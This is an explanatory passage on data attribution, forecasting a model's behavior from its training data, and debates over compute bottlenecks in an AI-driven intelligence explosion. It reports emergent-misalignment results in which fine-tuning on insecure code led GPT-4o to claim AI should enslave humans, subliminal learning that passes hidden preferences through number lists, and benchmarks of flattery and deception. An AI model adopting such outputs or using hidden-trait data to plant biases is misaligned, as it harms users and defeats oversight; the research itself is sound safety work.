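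How close the new dataset has to be to the original varies. Chen and colleagues found that MAGIC's correlation on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. In fine-tuning on TinyStories, it stayed above 0.99 at both levels of removal. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that the predictions became less accurate when they removed 20%. This happens because, as in the taxi example, the method extends a straight line from the original dataset, and the true effect curves away from it.

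These tests mostly concern small models or fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to language models trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and generated arithmetic. The calculation failed for a model with 86 million weights. In a deep network the loss can curve downward in some directions, which makes (1 − η*H*) larger than one, so a small change can grow at every step. In this model the calculated sensitivities grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which over 30,518 steps multiplies them by more than 10⁵⁰, beyond what single-precision numbers can hold. Capping the growth gave usable numbers, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, which could be chance.

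The calculation worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues continued training a model with 152 million weights for 100 steps from each of four points in its training. For these steps alone, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. But each stretch used less than 1% as many tokens as the full run, so we can't tell from these correlations what the model would have been like if the data had been different from the start. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) also differentiates through segments of a run to handle larger models. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) studies related approximate methods and finds that the learning rate and the length of the run largely determine one major part of their error.

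Removing a whole kind of data can have an effect that the individual scores don't predict. Some of the worked examples in the experiment's arithmetic text had strongly helpful scores and others had strongly harmful ones. The average was near zero, so adding up the scores would predict little net effect. But when Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples from a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have failed partly because it hadn't learned that format.

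The size of the scores was more informative than their sum. Among the four kinds of arithmetic text, removing those with more extreme scores, in either direction, did more damage. The rankings by score size and by damage matched exactly, though with only four kinds this would happen by chance one time in 24.

### From small models to large ones

If scores from a small model also held for a large one, developers would not need to differentiate through a large training run. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this with image networks of different sizes. Scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller predicted the largest ImageNet network's losses almost as well as its own scores did. The smaller networks' scores had correlations of at least 0.19 with those losses, and the largest network's own scores had a correlation of 0.21. All of these predictions were weak, though, and the researchers warn that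 more accurate methods may behave differently.

They got stronger results for larger changes in the data. They trained small and large language models on ten datasets, some from single sources and others built by selection methods, and compared the models' losses. The ranking of the datasets was mostly much the same for models with 57 million weights as for models with 760 million, though the smaller models used 175 times less computation. This held even on some tests where the small models answered no better than chance. Models with 40 million weights were less reliable on two of the six test sets, both of which involve answering questions. Like the searches for the best data mixture, these comparisons still relied on small training runs.

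MAGIC's scores for individual pieces of text may be too specific to one training run to transfer to another. Lee and colleagues compared scores for the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and found rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.09, so a block that helped one model was almost no more likely than any other to help the next. The differences in score between kinds of text did recur across runs. Researchers may therefore be able to use a small model to predict which kinds of data a larger one will be sensitive to, even if they can't use it to identify individual documents.

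## Can a forecaster read a dataset and predict how the trained model will behave?

Data attribution starts from a completed training run, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to know what fine-tuning on a dataset would do to her model. She needs a forecaster, a person or an AI system, who can read the data and predict the result. Few people expected the results of two 2025 experiments, although anyone could have read the training data beforehand.

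### Insecure code and lists of numbers

Jan Betley and colleagues reported one of them in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. Afterwards, the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the training requests gave a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security. "Emergent misalignment" now refers to any case in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave more broadly.

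Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as very surprising. This is good evidence that few of them would have predicted the results, but a rating of surprise isn't a probability, so it doesn't measure how accurate their forecasts would have been.

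In the other experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved a certain animal and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those lists, and the copy named that animal as its favorite much more often. *From Data to Behavior*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), gives an example from similar data. To extend the list 195, 323, 338, an ordinary model wrote 355, 374, 393, while a model instructed to love pandas wrote 343, 358, 373. Nobody could detect the preference for pandas by reading those numbers.

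Cloud and colleagues saw no effect when the two models had different base models, although Wang and colleagues cite later work in which traits did pass between different models. Cloud and colleagues also proved, under some assumptions, that if two models start from the same weights, a small enough step of training the second on the first's output moves the second toward the first, whatever the output is about. A theorist could have proved this before anyone ran the experiment, but the proof appeared in the same paper as the results. Because the proof depends on shared starting weights, a forecaster may need to know about the model as well as the data.

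### A benchmark of 5,000 forecasts

In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues tested how well AI systems can predict a trained model's behavior from its dataset. They used 17 language models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as flattery, deception and inventing facts. Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one kind of misbehavior in one subject, such as business advice that praises the customer's bad ideas. Six contain ordinary questions and correct answers. The other 16 come from two real fine-tuning collections, most with bad examples mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

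To measure each kind of misbehavior, the researchers prepared 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one bad answer. In one question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the bad answer calls this a great idea. Each model answered every question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after. The researchers counted a misbehavior as increased only if the rise was statistically significant and larger than the changes harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

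A forecaster receives information about the dataset, the model and the kind of misbehavior, then gives the probability that the misbehavior will increase. The test covered the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which appeared in the cases used to develop the forecasting methods. The misbehavior increased in 95 of the 426 test cases, or 22%.

Chen and colleagues compared forecasters by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia studies. Here it shows how well a forecaster ranks cases where the misbehavior increased above cases where it didn't, and random guessing scores 0.5.

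| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, predicting its own behavior | 0.448 |
| 17 frontier models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| Three frontier models that also see how weaker models turned out after training on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| A formula that combines four signals | 0.801 |

Some of the strongest AI models of 2026 therefore performed close to chance when they read 100 examples and gave a probability. The target models did worse than chance when forecasting their own behavior. Chen and colleagues point out that the target models are weaker than the frontier forecasters, so this may reflect poor forecasting in general rather than poor self-knowledge.

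### The four signals

The best method, which the researchers call the decomposed forecaster, combines four numbers that are available before the fine-tuning run.

- The base rate, *r*, is how often this kind of misbehavior increased in earlier fine-tuning runs with other models and datasets.
- The coherence score, *c*, measures how consistently the dataset pushes a model toward this misbehavior. GPT-5 searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 examples and writes a short report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the report to give the score.
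- The spillover score, *s*, is the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the 16 kinds of misbehavior.
- The prior tendency, *b*, is how often the model picks the bad answers before fine-tuning.

The spillover score comes from research on emergent misalignment, which suggests that a model trained on one kind of bad behavior may adopt a generally bad character. Datasets with a high spillover score tended to increase many kinds of misbehavior (correlation 0.79).

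With each signal measured in standard deviations from its average, the forecast is

probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), where *z* = −1.97 + 0.96*r* − 0.50*c* + 2.40*s* − 0.19*b*.

If all four signals are average, *z* is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. For a kind of misbehavior with a base rate one standard deviation above average, the forecast is 27%. For a dataset one standard deviation above average in both coherence and spillover, it is 48%. The weight on *c* is negative because the coherence and spillover scores are nearly the same (correlation 0.97) and the formula uses one to adjust the other, not because coherent bad data is safer. Dropping *c* hardly changes the results.

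The formula also gives better probabilities than the language model GPT-5.6 Sol does with the same four signals in its prompt. Chen and colleagues scored each by averaging the squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting an increase as 1 and no increase as 0, so lower scores are better. Forecasting 22% every time would score about 0.17. The formula scored 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula but scored 0.206, worse than the constant forecast.

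Three of the four signals are the same for every model, so the formula mainly estimates how hazardous a dataset is. But up to 40% of the variation in outcomes may depend on how a particular model reacts to a particular dataset. None of the 32 datasets hides a trait in unrelated numbers, and a method that relies on reading examples would probably miss such a trait.

Multiple-choice answers are also an imperfect guide to how a model behaves in conversation. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to choose which 244 of 1,000 ordinary conversations to delete before fine-tuning. This reduced the rise in bad multiple-choice answers for all four models tested, but for GPT-4.1, deleting 244 conversations at random reduced it more. When an AI auditor held conversations of up to 30 turns with the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models, the filtered data gave no clear advantage over the full data.

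### Measuring how a model reacts to the data

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem of finding hidden traits by reading. Their method uses the target model itself, before any training. It runs the model on the training examples and averages its internal state at the last token of each one. Then, while the model answers a test question, the method adds a multiple of this average at every layer:

new state = old state + *k* × average state over the training data.

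If the data contains a hidden preference for pandas, the change should make the model mention pandas more often. The researchers tested this on Qwen3-14B with four datasets that seemed unrelated to the preferences they were meant to pass on.

| Hidden preference | Mentions before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
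| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are close. The prediction for Reagan has the right direction, but a developer who relied on it would be badly unprepared for the actual result. For New York, the method predicted a rise, but the rate fell sharply. Fine-tuning on ordinary data lowered that rate even further, to 0.8%, so the drop may have had little to do with the hidden preference.

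The choice of *k* makes the successes harder to judge. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and kept the one that gave the strongest effect while the model still wrote coherently, which favors predicting a rise. With ordinary data, however, the predicted changes were too small to count, which suggests that the method detects something in the biased data. The researchers also set the threshold for a meaningful change separately for each model and task, so we don't know how well one fixed threshold would work. GPT-4o found nothing when it read the biased data, even with a prompt that explained subliminal learning.

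The method also predicted that Qwen3-14B would respond unsafely to harmful requests 44.9% of the time after training on insecure code and 45.1% of the time after training on secure code. The actual rates were 45.4% and 47.9%, up from 40.8% before training. Secure code raised the rate slightly more than insecure code did, which someone who read the two datasets would have been unlikely to guess.

In four timed comparisons, a prediction took 10% to 27% as much processor time as fine-tuning. The method needs access to the model's internal states, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. It may also work less well on mixed data, since every example in the biased datasets came from a model with the preference.

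### From one subject to another

How widely a behavior spreads seems to follow a fairly regular pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject, such as medicine, then measured how often the models behaved the same way in other subjects. They found that

probit(rate in the new subject) ≈ *a* + *b* × probit(rate in the training subject).

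The probit turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is −0.5 and *b* is 0.7. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on the new subject 31% of the time. For a model with a medical rate of 84%, the rate on the new subject would be 58%.

For each of the 14 pairs of subjects, one line roughly fitted all five models, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of at least 0.9. In a stricter test, which fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. The line can also fail for a particular model. When OLMo-3-7B was trained on extreme sports, its unsafe medical advice rose with a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

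Using this rule still requires a training run, because researchers can measure the rate in the training subject only after fine-tuning. The rule mainly saves testing in the other subjects, but it also helps a developer choose how to train. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line, so weaker spread came with weaker learning. Training only the last three layers gave a flatter line for unsafe advice. The slope from medicine to do-it-yourself projects was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three.

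Training a model to behave well can have side effects too. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite a finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. To study such effects, they took values from the document that describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. They trained models to follow one of 49 values at a time, then tested how this changed the models' choices when two of 66 values conflicted.

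The researchers predicted that training on one value would strengthen similar ones, and tried several ways of measuring similarity before training. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted the measured effect, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods compared the base model's internal states on examples of answers that follow or oppose each value, and reached 0.45. Predictions based on similarity can reach at most about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value can affect a second more than training on the second affects the first.

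Comparing descriptions is much cruder than reasoning about them, so a thoughtful reader might do better than 0.05. Still, the result suggests that the English meanings of two values are a poor guide to how training on one affects the other. The patterns of similarity were much the same across base models, with an average correlation of 0.84, so measurements on one model may help with forecasts for another.

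### Which research idea will win?

If forecasters could also predict which of two new methods would work better, researchers could skip many experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests this with pairs of competing ideas collected from conference papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training. The forecaster reads descriptions of both ideas, without results, and predicts which one does better on more benchmarks.

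They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarizes related papers. For comparison, 25 experts in language processing predicted the results of 45 pairs, with five experts for each pair.

| Forecaster | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with related papers | the same 45 | 64.4% |
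| GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning | 1,585 | about 52% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with related papers | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with related papers | 33 unpublished | 63.6% |

The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right. The experts' majority vote got 22, no better than a coin toss, and the best experts got 27, but 45 pairs is a small sample. The researchers picked the best experts by their scores on these same pairs, so 27 is an optimistic figure for human skill. The 33 unpublished pairs are a valuable test because no model could have read about them. The system got 21 of them right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

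Wen and colleagues also scored the models more strictly than the experts. They asked the models for each prediction twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, or 50% if the guesser always kept its first guess when the order changed. A model that scored 52% could therefore have some real skill if the order easily swayed its answers.

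In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used the same scoring rule on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on more than 10,000 pairs from language research. They trained one version to answer directly and another to write out its reasoning first.

| Forecaster | New pairs from language research | Pairs from other fields | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
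|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no further training | 61.1% | 46.0% | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B, answers directly | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasons first | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |

The small model beat GPT-5 by 16 points on language research, the field it had trained on, but had almost no advantage in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The pairs from those fields may also be harder, since GPT-5 did worse on them too. The small model still did far better than chance on them, so part of what it learned seems to apply outside language research.

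### Insight or past results?

A forecaster could predict correctly by understanding why a dataset or method has a certain effect, or by remembering how similar cases turned out. In these experiments, much of the skill seems to come from past results. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on outcomes raised its accuracy from about 52% to 77%. Fine-tuning it on its own written reasoning, keeping only the reasoning that led to correct predictions, gave 48%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was often unsound even when the prediction was right.

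A model can also forecast correctly without giving a substantive reason. As training continued, the version of Qwen3-8B that transferred best to other fields produced shorter and shorter outputs, often with only superficial reasons, such as that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Newer methods often win, so a model can use recency as a shortcut. Mule and colleagues found that most of their trained models relied on it for the easiest pairs, while Wen and colleagues found no such dependence in their system.

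We can partly separate how much the forecasts of misbehavior depend on past results from how much they depend on reading the dataset, because Chen and colleagues refitted the formula with some of its signals removed.

| Signals in the formula | AUROC over all cases | AUROC within one kind of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.713 | 0.500 |
| Base rate and prior tendency | 0.736 | 0.700 |
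| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 |

The base rate alone beat every frontier model that read the data and answered directly, but only because some kinds of misbehavior increase more often than others. A developer choosing between two datasets for the same model still needs a person or a program to read them, because the formulas in the first two rows use no information about the data.

Reading the data was also useful by itself, since ranking the cases by the coherence score alone, with no record of earlier outcomes, gave an AUROC of 0.717. But people who already knew about emergent misalignment designed the scores, so even this part of the method depends partly on what earlier training runs showed. Frontier models do badly when asked directly, and part of the reason may be that they have to judge the data, the model and the threshold for an increase at once.

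The formula's base rates and weights came from 154 fine-tuning runs, but it can forecast the outcome for a new dataset without another run. When frontier models were shown how weaker models turned out after training on the same data, most of the improvement in their forecasts came from the first such result. This weakens the disputed fourth premise for familiar kinds of behavior, because a useful forecast is often possible without training the model in question. But the forecasts rely on past training runs, so they are weak evidence that anyone could make them by reasoning alone.

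The real test of a forecaster's insight would be to predict an unprecedented kind of result, as emergent misalignment was for the researchers in Betley's survey. Chen and colleagues propose a modest version: leave some kinds of misbehavior out of the forecaster's training and see whether it can still recognize the datasets that cause them.

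## Would a more capable researcher need fewer training runs?

The best forecasts of how a model will behave rely on records of earlier training runs. A more capable researcher might learn as much from fewer runs, but people who study automated AI research disagree about how far this could go. Some expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers improve algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware. Tom Davidson sets out the main objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which is that machine learning is empirical, so nobody can work out beforehand what will succeed, and finding out by experiment takes computing power.

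### How far thinking can replace computing

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can replace another. For AI research, with *C* for the compute available for experiments and *T* for the amount of thinking, it gives

speed of progress = (½*C*^ρ + ½*T*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where *C*, *T* and the speed are all 1 today. If ρ is zero or more, enough thinking can make up for a fixed amount of compute. If ρ is negative and *C* stays at 1, *T*^ρ shrinks toward zero as thinking increases, and the speed can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). Davidson's illustration sets ρ at −0.2, which caps progress at 2⁵, or about 30 times today's speed, however many AI researchers there are and however clever they are.

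In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies imagined that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and thought 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much thinking. They guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster.

| ρ | Speed with 900 times the thinking | Cap on speed |
|---|---|---|
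| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | none |

By this formula, the researchers' guesses fit almost any value of ρ between −1 and 0, so they do little to settle the dispute.

Davidson doubts the cap for several reasons. Critics at the research group Epoch AI took ρ = −0.4 from American manufacturing, but most such estimates come from data in which the ratio of workers to equipment varied only about twofold, and in AI research it would change by orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, estimates of ρ are closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganize to use whatever is plentiful. More efficient algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. Davidson finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers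 would speed up progress less than tenfold, though he concedes that a skeptic could accept a low cap. His best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0.

Davidson also mentions an extreme case in which thinking replaces computing completely, with unlimited AI researchers doing the arithmetic of a training run in their heads. This is equivalent to doing Karpathy's run with pencil and paper, and Davidson agrees that it isn't practical. An AI system's thinking also uses chips. A model with 100 billion weights takes about 200 billion operations to write one token. If it did one step of arithmetic per token, working through an experiment this way would take about 200 billion times as much computation as running it.

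### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how readily AI companies substitute compute for employees. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ, the percentage by which a company increases its compute per employee when salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. In the formula above, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a σ below 1 means there is a cap.

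When they treated total research compute as the input, σ was 2.58, which means that thinking can easily replace compute. When they instead used the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

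Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, but the second estimate is meant to measure how companies trade those experiments against staff. The first estimate fell below 1, from 2.58 to 0.89, when they calculated compute prices differently.

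Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). By their rough calculation, AI progress would keep accelerating by itself if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and think it has been rising. They list a shortage of good data as a possible bottleneck alongside experimental compute, but also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data.

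### Statistics that somebody has already measured

According to the argument from natural data, one reason experiments might be hard to replace is that the relevant facts are in the data or appear only after training on it. But researchers can reuse a fact once somebody has measured it. For example, they don't need to count the word pairs in Wikipedia again or repeat the trials behind DCLM-Baseline.

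But how well a finding carries over depends on the corpus. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) adapted the fastText classifier that had performed best in the DataComp-LM trials and applied it to ClimbMix, 400 billion tokens that Nvidia had already filtered. At all five sizes tested, models trained on the documents it picked had a higher loss than models trained on randomly chosen ones. The loss test favored random selection because its text also came from ClimbMix, but the classifier's models also had lower average benchmark scores at four of the five sizes. A filter that helps on raw web text can apparently do harm on already filtered text.

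Developers also keep adding data sources that nobody has measured. For reinforcement learning, they build environments, which are sets of tasks with a program that scores the model's attempts. These attempts are the training data, and they change as the model learns, so developers have no fixed corpus to measure beforehand. One researcher Forethought interviewed pointed to robotics, where collecting data from the physical world would be very slow compared with the thinking available.

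### What a model trained on the text already knows

An AI system doing this research would start with an advantage that no person has, because it would have trained on much of the text that developers want to filter and on many of the papers that report earlier experiments. It might know roughly what a web corpus contains without looking.

A researcher who knows a corpus may still be unable to predict what training on it does. On Chen and colleagues' forecasting benchmark, frontier models did only slightly better than chance even after reading the training data.

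The rules that different models write for choosing data also suggest that training on the same text doesn't lead models to the same conclusions. Meng and colleagues had three language models, which had probably trained on much of the same public text, each write 200 rules for selecting documents from ClimbMix. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 used a document's topic and format in about 90% of their rules, while Gemini 3 Pro used them in 1% or 2%. Several kinds of rule may work equally well, but the models had to test their rules to find out.

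### Effects that small runs miss

Small runs can replace many large ones, since tests on small models usually show which of two datasets is better, but they can't reveal effects that appear only at scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes tests of several algorithmic improvements on a model with 165 million weights. Three improvements that help at any size together cut the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of about 3.5. He estimates that the transformer cuts compute by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale but saves little in small models, and that such scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. His team tested only one small size and inferred the rest from published work, so the 3.5 estimate is much better supported than the 99% estimate.

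Josephson treated data as fixed, but the effects of data can also depend on scale. Gu and colleagues found that small models learned almost nothing from biographies when these made up a share of the training data that would have been enough for larger models. One researcher in the Forethought interviews suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. A team that could train only models of GPT-2's size might have concluded that human ratings were useless as training data.

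In the Forethought essay, Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute. The world can therefore run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. Josephson answers that "small" experiments have grown too, and that a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips for one. Both can be right, in which case an experiment has to be large enough for the effect to appear but need not be close to the size of the final run. A lab could also plan a smaller final model, leaving enough compute for trial runs near that size.

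### Choosing better experiments

A more capable researcher could need fewer training runs by choosing more informative experiments. Suppose 16 filters look plausible, only one is good, and each run tests one filter. If she tests them in random order, she needs 8.5 runs on average to find the good one. If she first correctly narrows the list to four, she needs 2.5. Similarly, LinMix made better predictions than random mixtures while using half as many runs.

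The five interviewed researchers disagreed about how much room there is for improvement. One thought many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought a few experiments are probably worth far more than the rest, in which case a team that picked those more often would gain a lot. Other possible savings include stopping unpromising runs early and avoiding subtle mistakes, such as running a careful experiment on a misguided question.

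However, researchers acquire this judgment largely from experiments. They learn what tends to work by running experiments, watching other people's or reading the results, and part of what they know goes out of date as models and data change. In a simple model, a researcher sees *E* experiments a year, gains *s* units of judgment from each, and loses a fraction *d* of her judgment every year. Her judgment then settles at

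*J* = *sE*/*d*.

If her discoveries are proportional to *E* × *J*, halving her experiments cuts her discoveries to a quarter, because she runs half as many and chooses them half as well. To make up for this, she would have to learn four times as much from each experiment. An AI researcher might manage that, since it could read every published result and pass each lesson to all its copies. Nobody has measured *s* or *d*, so the model shows only why better thinking and more experiments are hard to separate.

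### What it costs to count, test and train

A rough calculation shows which training runs would be worth replacing. For the full run, take Llama 3.1 405B, which used 30.84 million hours on H100 chips according to Josephson, and assume 15 trillion tokens of text. Assume also that

- an H100 costs $2 an hour and an ordinary processor core 4 cents an hour,
- one core counts a million tokens a second,
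- chips do other training and scoring at the same speed as in the full run, about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Step | Time | Cost | Share of full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all pairs of adjacent tokens | 4,200 core-hours | $170 | 0.0003% |
| Train 800 tiny proxy models for 10 minutes each | 133 chip-hours | $270 | 0.0004% |
| Score all the text with a model of 0.5 billion weights | 12,700 chip-hours | $25,000 | 0.04% |
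| Train 100 proxy models with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens each | 51,000 chip-hours | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Do one trial with a tenth of the full run's compute | 3.1 million chip-hours | $6.2 million | 10% |
| Do the full run | 30.84 million chip-hours | $62 million | 100% |

Counting patterns in the data takes about as much compute as training hundreds of tiny models, so replacing those models with deduction would save almost nothing. Avoiding one failed trial at a tenth of full size would save about 60 times as much compute as doing without all 100 of the larger proxy models. Deduction is therefore most valuable for the effects that small runs miss, but those are also the hardest to deduce from small runs.

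Experiments at AI companies cost much more than these proxy runs suggest. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. At that ratio, a company that spent $62 million on a final run would spend about $560 million on experiments. A researcher who needed half as many experiments would free enough compute for four and a half more final runs. Outsiders don't know how many of those experiments are tests of data rather than of algorithms or designs.

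### AI agents that choose training data

In three studies from 2026, AI agents chose training data or recipes and improved them by experiment. None of the studies counts the runs people needed to develop the methods used for comparison, so they don't show directly whether agents need fewer.

In AutoData, each agent tested each of its 200 selection rules on four small models, for a total of 800 training runs. Meng and colleagues gave RegMix only 128 runs. The best rule lowered the loss of a 125-million-weight model by only about 0.1% compared with random choice. At 537 and 897 million weights, a rule from a separate search gave the best results. At 1.3 billion weights, neither rule beat random choice on loss, and benchmark scores were higher, but not significantly.

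The agents could have worked with very few statistics. In another test, GPT-5.5 found an equally good rule using only two of the eight features, the length of each document and the variety of its word sequences. These easily computed counts were enough to describe the documents, but the agent still had to train models to find out which values to prefer.

Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, let agents develop strategies for choosing data, designing rewards and ordering examples, while the model and training procedure stayed fixed. When the agents chose mathematics examples, models trained with their first strategies solved an average of 45.6% of the competition problems used for feedback, and models trained with their final strategies solved 54.4%. On four benchmarks the agents never saw, the selected strategy averaged 65.6%, compared with 59.7% for random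 selection. The largest gain, 13 percentage points, was four problems on a 30-problem competition. Later improvements on the feedback problems didn't always carry over to new ones. The full system, in which agents analyzed each run and kept a record of findings, did better than versions with less feedback, which fits the view that judgment comes from experiments.

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest comparison with human work. Coding agents had ten attempts to choose 10,000 of 665,000 examples for training a model to answer questions about images. Claude Code's best attempts averaged 33.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 33.3 and 33.2 for two published methods and 32.5 for the best of ten random selections. The agents had an advantage over the published methods because they saw their scores on the same benchmarks after each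 attempt.

Most of the agents' attempts were small adjustments. In one session, only two of the ten attempts introduced a new kind of method, and most of the others changed how much data came from each source. Giving the agents a list of strategies or access to papers didn't change this much. When Kang and colleagues required an agent to cite and adapt a published method at every attempt, it devised a rule that beat the published methods with a tenth as much data. It needed few runs of its own partly because it could build on other people's. In longer sessions, results kept improving up to 50 attempts without a clear plateau, so a lab with such agents would have a reason to run more experiments.
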